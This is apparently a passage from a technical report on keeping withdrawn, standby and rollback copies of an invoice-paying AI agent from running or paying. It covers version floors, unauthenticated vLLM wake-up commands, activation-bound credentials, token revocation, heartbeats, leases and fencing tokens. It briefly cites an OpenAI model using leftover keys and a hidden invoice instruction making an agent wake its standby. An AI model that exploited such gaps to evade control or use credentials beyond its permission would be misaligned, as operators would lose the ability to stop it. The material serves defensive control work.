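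A newly rented server has no stored floor (the lowest release number its launcher will accept). If the launcher defaults to zero, it will accept every release the company has ever signed. The company should therefore keep the floor in a service outside the servers, and the launcher should start nothing if it cannot read the floor. Restoring that service from an old backup would also restore an old floor, so staff should check the floor against a separate record after any restore.

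An anti-rollback check can also be present but have no effect. Mend.io's *Vulnerability Database* describes such a fault in go-tuf, a program that implements The Update Framework. For most of its files, go-tuf compared each new version number with zero instead of the previous version number, so the check always passed. Trying to launch version 6 with its genuine signature would reveal such a fault.

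The version floor can also block good releases. The Update Framework describes a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker raises a version number so far that later genuine releases look old. A typing error could do the same, so the floor service should refuse any increase beyond the highest number that two people have signed. A floor also does not stop an attacker from withholding newer lists and continuing to present the latest one the launcher has seen. An expiry date on the list limits how long that can continue.

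### Passing the check with a deliberate rollback

If the floor rose with every release, the company could not return to version 7. Android has two rules for this. Where operators go back only because an update has failed, the floor should rise after the new release has proved that it works. Where they may go back at other times, the floor should be the highest value that still lets every usable release start. For a set K of releases that the company keeps for use, this is the smallest number in the set:

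floor = min r(v), for v in K

Suppose versions 6, 7 and 8 have release numbers 41, 42 and 43, and the company keeps versions 7 and 8 for use. The floor is 42, so version 7 can start and version 6 cannot.

After a rollback to version 7, this floor doesn't block the withdrawn version 8, whose number is above it. The company can remove version 8 from the list of allowed versions, and it can also reissue version 7 as a new release. To do that, it leaves the weights unchanged, signs a new record that gives the bundle the number 44, and raises the floor to 44.

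| Signed release | Number | With the floor at 42 | With the floor at 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6 | 41 | Refused | Refused |
| Version 7, original release | 42 | Allowed | Refused |
| Version 8 | 43 | Allowed | Refused |
| Version 7, reissued | 44 | Allowed once signed | Allowed |

The rollback now passes the same check as an upgrade, and no other old release becomes available. A reissue also fits Zhu and Wang's rule that a restored version needs new authorisation. Shadow releases should have a separate counter, so testing version 9 does not affect which versions may pay invoices.

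If the floor has been raised and the reissued version 7 doesn't work, the company has nothing to go back to until it signs another release. It can reduce this risk by starting version 7 without permission to pay, checking that it works, and raising the floor just before the changeover. If version 8 is already doing harm, the company should stop it first and accept the wait.

Android also has an unlocked mode, in which a phone can start despite a failed version check. Someone must be physically present to turn this mode on, and doing so erases the user's data and resets the stored minimum versions to zero. If a company built a similar emergency switch into its launcher, staff under pressure would probably use it, and any release the company had ever signed could then start. Reissuing the one release it needs takes longer but leaves the check in force.

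### Standbys that are already loaded

The standby version 8 may have passed the launch checks weeks ago, and they don't run again when it receives work. If it is asleep, it must be woken first. At vLLM's sleep level 1 the weights stay in ordinary memory, but a server waking from level 2 has to read them from disk again. The files may have changed since the server first started, so the operator should keep them on read-only storage or check their hashes before the reload. Staff cannot rely on the server's status report alone, because vLLM reports a server as asleep until every part is awake, even if its weights are already loaded.

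According to vLLM's *Security*, the server's access key protects only certain addresses, and the wake-up address is not one of them. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can therefore use the wake-up command while it is enabled. The web version of the command exists only in development mode, which the same document says operators should never use in production. That mode also exposes a command that can run arbitrary methods inside the server. Yet vLLM's guide to the sleep feature uses development mode for servers on trusted networks. An operator who wants sleeping standbys in production can run this mode behind strict network rules, or write a small program that calls vLLM's sleep and wake functions directly and has its own login check.

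Even with development mode off, the commands that resume a paused server and replace its weights work without the key. An optional second control port has no login check. A single call without the key can therefore wake a paused standby. If the operator has set up weight transfer, someone could also load version 7's weights into the standby without launching anything, so the launch checks would never run.

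Only the failover controller and a few named engineers should be able to send the commands that load, launch or wake a copy. vLLM recommends a firewall and a reverse proxy, a program in front of the server that forwards requests only to listed addresses. While the standby is inactive, the proxy should also block ordinary requests.

The active copy should not be able to reach the commands either. If its harness can run code the model writes, that code may be able to contact other machines on the company's network. vLLM warns that its demonstration code tool runs without network isolation by default. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then lead the active version 8 to wake its own standby. The company can test for this by sending a wake-up call from where the harness runs the model's code and confirming that the call fails.

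### Recovery time and the checks that remain

Launch checks protect a copy that has not started, but starting takes time. Reading a one-terabyte copy from storage at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds. At that speed, a company with a 30-second recovery target cannot keep its standby only as stored files. It would have to read more than 33 gigabytes a second to meet the target, even if every other step took no time.

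The other steps in starting a model can take longer than reading its weights. In tests by vLLM, switching to a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 37.6 seconds on average when the server had to start afresh, so even a small model can miss a 30-second target. At two bytes per parameter, this model's weights take up little more than a gigabyte. With level 2 sleep, the server also read the weights from disk, but the switch took 0.85 seconds because the server process had kept running.

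Downloading the weights from elsewhere may take far longer. In Kliukovkin's tests, a copy with 140 gigabytes of files took about 39 minutes to fetch them from object storage and answer its first request. At that rate a terabyte would take more than four and a half hours, though the test machine's disk was slow. When the machine already held the files in a ready-to-use package, starting took 11.7 seconds. The test used a tiny model padded with random data, so that figure excludes the time needed to load a large model into graphics processors. An encrypted rollback copy on the machine's own fast disk avoids the download and still has to pass the launch checks.

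Verifying the files also takes time. Kliukovkin reports that hashing 140 gigabytes during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53 percent. Those downloads ran at only about 0.06 gigabytes a second. If one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes a second, it needs more than eight minutes for a terabyte. At least five such cores would be needed to keep up with a disk that delivers 10 gigabytes a second.

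Level 1 sleep avoids the disk. vLLM's reported wake-up times for large models are about 3 to 6 seconds, and the largest model tested had 235 billion parameters at roughly one byte each. If that model took 6 seconds and the time grows in proportion to size, a terabyte of weights would take about 26 seconds. This rough estimate leaves little room within a 30-second target. Level 1 sleep would also tie up a terabyte of ordinary memory.

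The table assumes a terabyte of weights for each copy, and a disk that delivers 10 gigabytes a second.

| Copy | Time until ready | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6, withdrawn, with its key blocked | Cannot start until the company approves it again | Key release, signature, list, floor and launch rule |
| Version 7, rollback, encrypted on local disk | 100 seconds plus start-up | Key release, signature, list, floor and launch rule |
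| Version 8, standby asleep at level 2 | At least 100 seconds | Access to the wake-up command, and a hash check if the operator adds one |
| Version 8, standby asleep at level 1 | About 26 seconds, by the rough estimate | Access to the wake-up command |
| Version 8, standby loaded and awake | Almost none | Network rules for ordinary requests |
| Version 9, shadow | Already running | None at launch, so its tools and credentials have to restrict it |

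The invoice company can tolerate a short delay, so it can keep its standby on local disk, where every launch check still applies. A company with a 30-second target and a terabyte of weights needs level 1 sleep or an awake standby, which makes its network rules much more important.

### Who can get around these controls

An administrator who can edit the launch rules can allow any copy to run. Kliukovkin's proposal does not protect against this, because it assumes that the launch request and the cluster's rules are trustworthy. The company can limit the damage by putting different people in charge of the key service, so that a cluster administrator who deletes the admission rule still lacks version 6's key. This separation fails if the two groups of administrators work together, and it does not stop a copy that is already running.

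An attacker who takes over the launch system can do more damage if that system also holds the signing keys. The Update Framework advises that stealing a key used by an automated system should not put anyone at immediate risk, so the keys that approve releases should stay offline with the people who use them. Attestation helps if the attacker modifies the launcher, because the launcher's hash changes and the key service refuses it. If the attacker instead orders an unmodified launcher to start version 7, attestation would succeed and version 7 is on the list, so only the lack of a current activation would stop the launch.

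These controls don't work on copies on other people's machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run them with a launcher that makes no checks. Liu and Tsai examined collections from 61 publishers. Compressed versions that people had already downloaded would still work if a developer withdrew the original model. A thief with unencrypted weights can also run them without checks. Encryption protects files stolen from storage, but not weights copied from an ordinary server's memory while it runs. The company cannot stop such a copy from running, but it can prevent the copy from accessing the company's bank credentials.

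## Keeping credentials away from inactive copies

A copy that passes the launch checks still needs a credential before any service will act on its requests. The company can therefore require that an inactive copy hold no usable credential and receive one only when it is activated. Under this rule, if a forgotten timer starts version 7, the payment service will refuse all of that version's payment requests.

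Keys break this rule when they are left in stored files, such as a harness's settings, an agent's memory, a log, or a snapshot of a whole machine. Deleting a file doesn't invalidate the key in it, and other files may contain the same key, so the company should replace every key it finds. In 2026 an OpenAI model used key material that earlier agent activity had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

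Restoring a snapshot can also bring back an approval that an agent has already used. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on agents that save and restore their state, describes an employee who obtains a manager's single-use approval for a deletion. After the agent has used the approval, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after it was granted and tries to use it again. Under the paper's rule, a used credential must stay used after a restore, which requires a record of its use outside the snapshot. Under Zhu and Wang's rule for restored versions, version 7's old activation record must not be reused either.

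### Issuing a credential on activation

The company needs an issuing service that gives out tokens, which are signed statements that each name a copy, the service it may use and an expiry time. When the active copy fails, the failover controller or an authorised person records an activation for the standby. The standby requests a token and signs the request with its own private key. The issuing service checks the signature, looks for a current activation and returns a token for the payment service. It repeats these checks at every renewal, so the standby can't get new tokens once its activation ends.

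Restarting a copy should not count as activating it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when it restarts an environment. This deals with leftover credentials, but if such a program issued new ones without checking that the copy had been activated, a timer that restarted version 7 would also give it new access to the bank.

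*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. The standby and the stored version 7 would be registered, so the issuing service has them on record but gives them no payment token. A newly withdrawn version 8 would be suspended while engineers look for the fault. Version 6 would be retired, and its record kept as evidence of what that copy did.

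If a standby never logs in, its login may fail when the company needs it, perhaps because nobody registered its key. The company can catch this early by having the standby log in with a token that works only at a test bank.

Some services accept only a long-lived key, and the company's bank may be one of them. In that case, an intermediary can hold the bank key and accept short-lived tokens from the copies. Zhou and Zhang describe several designs of this kind. In one, SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a particular operation, and carries it out. The company's payment service can act as the custodian. Then no copy has the bank key, and the company does not have to change it each time it withdraws a version.

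### A separate identity for each copy

If both copies of version 8 log in under one identity, the company cannot cut off one without cutting off the other. AWS customers have the same problem with roles, which are sets of permissions that several callers can use. AWS warns that denying all permissions to a role disrupts everyone using it, and recommends revoking access for the individual identity behind a session instead.

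In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) proposes giving every running instance a new identity, never reused, that records which program launched it and for which task. Version 7 would therefore have a different identity each time it started, even if its files were identical. However, no new instance can begin work while the service that issues identities is down. The company can avoid this by registering identities in advance, although the copy still needs a token.

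### Tokens that expire and tokens bound to a key

A short-lived token limits how long a withdrawn copy can act if nothing else stops it. Artis suggests a default lifetime of five minutes and a limit on the number of renewals. If a task takes two minutes, a 15-minute token stays valid for 13 minutes after the work is done.

The active copy needs the issuing service for each renewal. If it renews a 15-minute token after 10 minutes, the token will have at least five minutes left when an outage begins, so an outage shorter than that has no effect. In a 20-minute outage, the token would expire after 5 to 15 minutes, and payments would stop for the rest of the outage, delaying 100 to 300 invoices.

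Many tokens work for anyone who obtains them, but a key-bound token works only if its holder also signs requests with a specific private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which secure hardware creates the key and the agent receives short-lived tokens bound to it. If somebody copied version 7's files to another machine, the token would not work there. The key is destroyed when the identity platform revokes access.

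Until then, version 7 can still sign requests on its own machine, so key binding does not restrict it there. Key binding also makes a failed machine harder to replace, because the new machine needs a registered key. The company should register the standby's key in advance, since it cannot register keys while the issuing service is down.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working unless a supervising program keeps renewing them. The supervisor signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. An agent has to include a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a service. The service checks the signature with a key it stored earlier and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age, so it does not need to contact anyone. The operator cuts off an agent by stopping the heartbeats.

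An agent can continue for at most W + h + e after that, where W is the greatest age that a service accepts, h is the interval between heartbeats, and e is the clock error. If W is 30 seconds and h is 10, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error. Deochake tested the design with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A hierarchy of 49 agents lost access within the predicted time. In another test, an agent that hidden instructions had led past its other safeguards made no tool calls after revocation. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over ordinary tokens, assuming those tokens last an hour. Compared with 15-minute tokens, the improvement is about 22-fold.

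The heartbeat is a form of lease, and it fails closed. If a network fault separates the active copy from its supervisor, services will soon refuse that copy, because they cannot distinguish the fault from a revocation. A grace period reduces such mistakes but lets a withdrawn copy keep its access for the same extra time. An attacker who steals the supervisor's signing key can forge heartbeats until every service is notified that the key is invalid. Deochake relies on secure hardware to prevent the theft.

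The signed part of a heartbeat contains the supervisor's key and the time but does not name an agent, so two copies with the same supervisor key could use the same heartbeat. The company should give each copy a separate heartbeat key so that the standby cannot use a heartbeat meant for the active copy.

### What an outage of the issuing service costs

A service can also check a token with the issuing service at every request. This shortens the time in which a withdrawn copy can act, but makes payments depend on the issuing service being continuously available.

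| Method | How long a withdrawn copy can act | Effect of an outage at the issuing service |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Until someone replaces the key | None |
| 15-minute token | Up to 15 minutes, plus clock error | The active copy stops when its token expires, and the standby cannot take over |
| 15-minute token bound to a key | The same, but only with access to the key | The same, and a replacement machine cannot register a key |
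| Heartbeat | About 40 seconds, plus clock error | If the supervisor is down too, the active copy stops within that time |
| Check at every request, failing closed | Until its next request | All payments stop at once |
| Check at every request, allowing payments on error | Until its next request, or throughout an outage | Payments continue, including those from withdrawn copies |

The standby has no payment token when an outage begins, so the issuing service, like the key service, needs its own second site. A long-lived emergency key on the standby would also work but would break the rule.

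*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared simplified models of such methods on 1,000 simulated gateways, the programs that check an agent's calls before passing them on. One test disconnected a fifth of the gateways from the normal revocation path. Checking every request took 600 messages per gateway, and failing closed reduced availability by 20 percent. Heartbeats took 12 messages per gateway. Sending revocations directly, with a second path to repair gaps, took about 8 and did not reduce availability. These results depend on the models' settings, so the company would have to measure its own system.

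### Revocation on three identity platforms

Identity platforms let operators revoke a token before it expires. However, many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and keeps working during an outage, but these services will accept a revoked token until it expires.

Okta, an identity company, offers what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens, so the agent cannot obtain new ones. Existing tokens stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them. Administrators must trigger the switch manually, although Okta plans to add automatic triggers. During a rollback from version 8 to version 7, disabling an authorization server that both versions share would also prevent version 7 from obtaining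 tokens.

In Microsoft's Entra ID platform, an administrator can disable one agent's identity or the blueprint behind several identities. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a policy that blocks tokens for every agent identity in an organisation. If set up as instructed, the policy starts in report-only mode and blocks nothing until somebody enforces it. Agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio may have ordinary application identities, which the policy would not cover. Deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents' identities, but Microsoft allows 30 days to undo the deletion.

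Access tokens from Entra ID usually last 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft applies its access policies when an agent requests a token, so a new policy may not affect a token the agent already has. Continuous access evaluation can end access sooner by notifying services directly of events such as the disabling of an identity. For programs' identities, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Developers have to opt in, and the feature excludes managed identities, a kind of identity that Azure's automation service uses. Where the feature applies, a disabled program can lose access within minutes, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026). An administrator can also trigger it by marking the program as compromised, according to Office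 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

The security firm ERNW tested the feature with user accounts and found that only 33 of 740 Microsoft services supported it (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, 2026). ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. It timed revocations at four services, measuring each event three times, and most took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The program that requests a token chooses whether the token allows early revocation. Tokens that allow it can last up to 28 hours, although only 7 of the 33 services issued such long ones. An operator can cut their lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

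AWS's temporary credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. AWS checks the attached permissions at every request, so an operator can stop a copy before its credentials expire by removing those permissions. The removal may need a few minutes to take effect, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An operator can also block every session that began before a chosen time. This block does not affect requests signed with long-term keys, and valid users can continue by starting a new session, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. A withdrawn copy could also start a new session unless the operator removes its right to do so.

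### Permissions that outlast a revoked token

Revoking one token may leave other permissions in place. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what may remain: derived credentials, cached authorisation and work that a service has already accepted. For example, version 7 might exchange a 15-minute token for a 12-hour session just before the company revokes the token, leaving the session open. The company can prevent this by making every derived session end no later than the token it came from.

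A copy may also have permission from more than one source. Suppose the payments team and the reporting team have each allowed version 7 to read invoices. If one team withdraws its permission, the other's remains. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that software can fail to revoke access even when both teams withdraw. If it processes each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that version 7 still has the other permission, and it revokes nothing. Agents with more than one source of permission appeared in 13 of the paper's 25 test cases in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. To stop a particular copy, the company should revoke everything under that copy's identity.

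Revocation is harder when the service belongs to another organisation. Okta, which sells identity software, argues that connected organisations have no standard way to receive one another's revocations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, also describes revocation as largely unsolved. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, an existing protocol for sending revocations, but the bank would have to support it. The company does not need that support if only its own payment service holds the bank key.

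### How many payments a withdrawn copy could make

Suppose the payment service runs eight gateways that check tokens and forward payments to the bank. The company withdraws version 8, stops its renewals and sends out a revocation. Version 8 can continue to pay through gateway g until its token expires there or the revocation arrives, whichever is first:

x(g) = min(T + e, d(g))

T is the time left on the token, e is the clock error, and d(g) is the delay before gateway g applies the revocation. Version 8 can act for as long as the largest x(g), so the slowest gateway determines the total time. If gateway g handles r(g) payments a minute, version 8 can make at most the sum of r(g) × x(g) payments over all the gateways.

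In the worst case, version 8 has just received a new 15-minute token when the revocation is sent, and one of the eight gateways never receives the revocation. If 20 payments a minute are spread evenly over the gateways, each handles 2.5 a minute. With 10 seconds allowed for clock error, version 8 can use the gateway that missed the revocation for 910 seconds and make about 38 payments. This assumes that the other seven apply the revocation at once. If they took 30 seconds, the upper limit in Artis's design, version 8 could make nearly nine more payments.

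The total depends on payments being spread evenly across the gateways. If the harness or a load balancer sends refused payments to another gateway, all 20 payments a minute may end up at the one that still accepts them. The total would then be about 303. A payment refused because of a revoked token should therefore not be retried at another gateway.

The table gives the totals for other lifetimes if nothing ends the credential early, with the same clock error.

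| Credential | Payments if one gateway misses the revocation | Payments if all eight miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat, 40 seconds | About 2 | About 17 |
| 5-minute token | About 13 | About 103 |
| 15-minute token | About 38 | About 303 |
| 90-minute token | About 225 | About 1,800 |
| 12-hour session | About 1,800 | About 14,400 |
| 28-hour token | About 4,200 | About 33,600 |

The OpenID Foundation's white paper suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, which limits the harm even if revocation is late. A credential for 10 payments would allow only 10 if all eight gateways shared one count, but an inactive copy could make 80 if each gateway counted separately. The active copy would also need a new credential every 30 seconds, so an outage of the issuing service would stop it almost immediately.

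### When a revocation is complete

A gateway can miss a revocation even though the sender's records show a successful delivery. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored it |
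| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the revoked permission and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period |

They treat a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. Records that end at C3 cannot show whether a revocation is complete, because two systems may have identical records up to that stage even though every gateway in one refuses the agent and a gateway in the other still accepts it.

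The main experiment used 16 machines in one AWS region. Eight were gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server) and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the agent's calls, and a program that caused the fault. Each receiver passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked only the connection between the second receiver and its gateways.

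The researchers then sent 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. The second receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and the calls took effect. The first receiver's gateways refused the other 113. The gateways refused all 225 calls when the fault was absent and again after it was repaired. The researchers ran this sequence 30 times on each of two sets of machines and got the same counts every time. In a smaller test with different policy software, 112 calls also got through.

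The 49.78 percent share (112 of 225) results from how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers and is not an estimate of how often such faults occur. If the same fault cut off four of the invoice company's gateways, version 8 could make about 152 payments with a 15-minute token.

The replayed calls could not show how an agent would react to a refusal, so the researchers also ran a live agent on GPT-4.1 mini, another small OpenAI model. It worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and they revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 of 20 runs. The gateways allowed them all, and the calls caused 145 changes to files and databases. The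 difference in call counts partly reflects the agent's behaviour, since it could change its plan or stop after a refusal. The agent succeeded in only 4 of its 60 runs, so the test provides little evidence about more capable agents.

The set-up has other limits. The researchers wrote the receivers and gateways in the main experiment themselves, and Keycloak's message feature was experimental. They tested only one kind of fault, at one point in the path. A verdict of "complete" covers only the gateways, calls and period the operator listed beforehand, so it cannot rule out effects through an unlisted gateway.

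Even receipts from every gateway may not be enough to show that a revocation is complete. The researchers checked three rules against eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating storage at the receiver as completion gave seven false "complete" results, and treating gateway receipts as completion gave five. Their full rule gave none, though they had designed these cases to test it. The invoice company should therefore compare the gateways' receipts with the bank's record of payments.

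If one gateway's receipt is missing, the company should disconnect that gateway from the bank. Keycloak may not resend the revocation automatically, because it treats an acknowledged message as delivered. If the company cannot disconnect the gateway, it has to wait 15 minutes and 10 seconds for the token to expire, and then check every payment that went through that gateway in the meantime.

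## Making services refuse actions from the wrong copy

If the company starts the standby as soon as the active copy stops answering, two copies may have working credentials. Waiting for the old copy's credentials to expire prevents this but delays invoices. To avoid both problems, the company can start the standby at once and have the payment service refuse requests from the old copy, even if its key is still valid. This requires a way to identify the current copy without relying on the copies' own answers, since both may say they are current.

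### Split brain

Suppose the failover controller checks the active version 8 every second and has had no answer for ten seconds. The controller cannot tell whether the server has crashed, is working normally behind a broken network link, or has paused and is about to resume. Hazelcast's *FencedLock*, the manual for a lock shared by programs on different machines, explains that this is why no lock service can guarantee that only one program acts at a time.

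Pauses can easily outlast a health check. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes programs that stop for several minutes to clear unused memory, and an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. An agent's harness may also wait minutes for the model's answer before it sends a payment.

If the controller starts the standby while the first copy is still working, both copies pay invoices, as in the network failure described earlier. Engineers call this split brain, and it can happen without any faulty software.

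If someone copies an agent's folder to a second server, both copies have the same identifier, as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out. The identifier cannot show which copy should continue, so something outside the copies has to record which one has authority.

### Leases

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed a way to limit how long a failed computer can delay others. A lease gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. In one example, a workstation receives a 10-second lease on a program file, and the file server will not change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

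The invoice company can treat the right to pay the same way. A lock service, which records which copy holds that right, gives the active copy a 10-second lease, and the copy renews it every few seconds. If the renewals stop, the lock service waits for the lease to expire and then gives the standby a new lease. The wait delays about three invoices, whereas a 10-minute lease would delay 200.

The holder has to stop slightly before the lock service considers the lease expired. Gray and Cheriton give the time it can safely use as:

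usable time = max(0, T − (m + 2p) − e)

The holder of a lease can use it for its full length minus the time a message takes to travel, the time each computer needs to process the message, and an allowance for differences between clocks. If travel and processing take 0.1 seconds in all and the clock allowance is 0.5 seconds, the holder can use a 10-second lease for 9.4 seconds.

The allowance must be at least as large as the actual clock error. If the lock service's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slow, the old copy may still be using the lease when the standby receives the next one. Errors in the other direction only cause extra renewals.

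Clock errors can also defeat a lock that several servers grant together. Kleppmann gives an example using Redlock, a method in which a program holds the lock once a majority of servers have granted it. One program obtains the lock from servers A, B and C. C's clock then jumps forward, so C treats the lock as expired, and a second program obtains it from C, D and E. Both programs now hold the lock. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), published a rebuttal the next day, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusions.

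Even with perfect clocks, a lease works only if its holder stops in time, and a paused program cannot stop itself. Suppose version 8 checks its lease, finds four seconds left, and freezes before sending a payment. When it resumes half a minute later, it sends the payment even though the lease has expired. Another check just before sending would not help, because the pause can come after any check. According to Kleppmann, the HBase database used to have this fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that when a lease expires, the control system may give the work to another worker, but it has no evidence that the previous one has stopped.

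The company could wait longer before giving the lease to the standby. Chubby, Google's lock service, waits like this for services that cannot check who holds a lock. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, calls the wait a lock-delay and describes it as imperfect. It could last up to a minute, which is long enough for most delays but not for GitHub's 90-second delay.

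A lease's expiry can also harm a healthy holder. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that keeps one agent's task from destroying something another task depends on. When a healthy task missed a renewal, the gate treated its lease as expired and allowed a destructive action against that task.

### Fencing tokens

Burrows and Kleppmann both describe a way for the service to reject the late request. The lock service increases a number, called the epoch, each time the lock passes to a new holder. The holder attaches this number to every request as a fencing token, and the service receiving the requests rejects any whose token is lower than the highest it has received.

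```
Lock service, when it grants a new lease:
    epoch = epoch + 1
    save epoch to disk
    give the holder (epoch, expiry time)

Payment service, for each request:
    if request.token < highest_seen:
        refuse
    else:
        highest_seen = request.token
        save highest_seen to disk
        make the payment
```

In Chubby, the token is a short string called a sequencer. It contains the lock's name, whether the holder has exclusive or shared use, and a number that rises whenever the lock goes from free to held. Burrows says adding such a check to an existing program that writes to a file server takes two statements and one extra parameter.

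The timeline below uses Kleppmann's token numbers, 33 and 34. It assumes that the lock service waits one extra second to allow for clock error.

| Time | Event | Highest token the payment service has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The first copy receives a 10-second lease with token 33 and pays an invoice | 33 |
| 6 s | It checks its lease and freezes before paying invoice 501 | 33 |
| 10 s | The lease expires | 33 |
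| 11 s | The standby receives a lease with token 34 | 33 |
| 12 s | The standby pays invoice 501 with token 34 | 34 |
| 40 s | The first copy resumes and sends a payment for invoice 501 with token 33, which the service refuses | 34 |

The refusal does not depend on any clock, on how long the pause lasted, or on the first copy detecting that it has lost the lease.

Readers can reproduce this sequence with two small programs from etcd, an open-source store that can act as a lock service. The first client takes the lock and pauses. The reader revokes that client's lease and starts a second client, which takes the lock and writes to a test store. When the first client resumes, the test store refuses its write.

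Both the payment service and the lock service must keep reliable records. If the payment service loses the highest number it has seen when it restarts, it will accept 33 again. The lock service must never give two holders the same number. Kleppmann notes that a single server may lose its counter when it fails, and that separate counters on several servers get out of sync. The servers therefore need a consensus method, in which a majority must agree on each increase.

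Chubby usually runs on five servers and needs three of them working. If the invoice company put three in one data centre and two in the other, losing the first would leave Chubby without a majority. With two in each data centre and one at a third site, Chubby would survive the loss of any one site. It typically needed a few seconds to replace a failed lead server, but Burrows saw delays of up to 30 seconds. During such a delay the company could not move authority to the standby, and ten invoices could be late.

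### Installing the new epoch before the standby starts

The algorithm above does not block the old copy until the standby first uses its new token, a gap the usual example does not show. Suppose the old copy resumes at 11.5 seconds instead of 40. The standby already has token 34 but has not used it, so the highest token the payment service has received is still 33. The service accepts the old copy's payment for invoice 501. Half a second later the standby pays the same invoice with token 34, and the service accepts that payment too.

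etcd's demonstration does not test this order, because the second client writes before the first one resumes. For a stored file the gap may be harmless. If the new holder also sends its token when it reads the file, any late write from the old holder either arrives before that read, so the new holder sees it, or arrives afterwards and fails. Kleppmann accordingly recommends tokens on every access. A payment, however, cannot be overwritten. It also violates the effect requirement, because the standby was the authorised copy when the old copy's payment reached the bank.

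The gap lasts longer when there are several services. Suppose each of the company's eight gateways separately records the highest token it has received, and the standby makes 20 payments a minute. If the load balancer uses the gateways in turn, token 34 reaches the last one 21 seconds after the first. If it picks gateways at random, reaching all eight takes about 22 payments on average, or roughly a minute. A gateway reserved for foreign payments might accept token 33 for days.

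The remedy follows from what the company wants at the moment the standby becomes active. Let n be the new epoch, a the moment of activation, and c(s) the lowest token that service s accepts. The old copy has no way in if:

c(s) ≥ n at time a, for every service s

If a service updates its epoch only when a request arrives, it won't have the new epoch until the standby sends its first request, which is always after the standby is activated. Until then, the service can still accept requests from the old copy. The company therefore has to send the new epoch to every service in a separate message and activate the standby only after all of them have confirmed it.

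```
Authority record:
    save the new epoch n
    send a signed "install n" to every service
    wait for every confirmation
    activate the standby with token n

Each service, on receiving a valid "install n":
    if n > current:
        current = n
        save current to disk
    confirm current

Each service, for each request:
    if request.token != current:
        refuse
```

The service also now requires a number equal to the current epoch, instead of accepting any number not lower than the highest it has seen. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses this stricter rule, which also protects against a number that is too high. Under the first algorithm, a faulty copy that sent token 1,000,000 would cause the service to refuse every later copy. Under the stricter rule, only a signed message from the authority record can raise the number the service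 checks against.

Burrows describes two ways for a service to check a sequencer. The service can compare it with the latest sequencer it has seen, which leaves the gap, or with its own cached copy of Chubby's records. Before Chubby changes cached data, it notifies every program holding a copy and waits until each has acknowledged the notice or its lease on the copy has expired. The installation procedure follows the same order when it changes authority.

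After the services install token 34, no copy can make payments for a short time, because the services refuse token 33 and the standby is not yet active. This gap usually lasts only until the last confirmation arrives. If one gateway does not respond, the company can cut that gateway's connection to the bank and then activate the standby for the other seven.

The company can also limit how old a gateway's revocation data may be. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the program that checks actions refuses them if its revocation data is older than a fixed limit. With a 10-second limit, the company could wait a little over 10 seconds and then activate the standby. Like other leases, this one can fail, because a gateway could check the data's age, freeze, and send the payment after it resumes.

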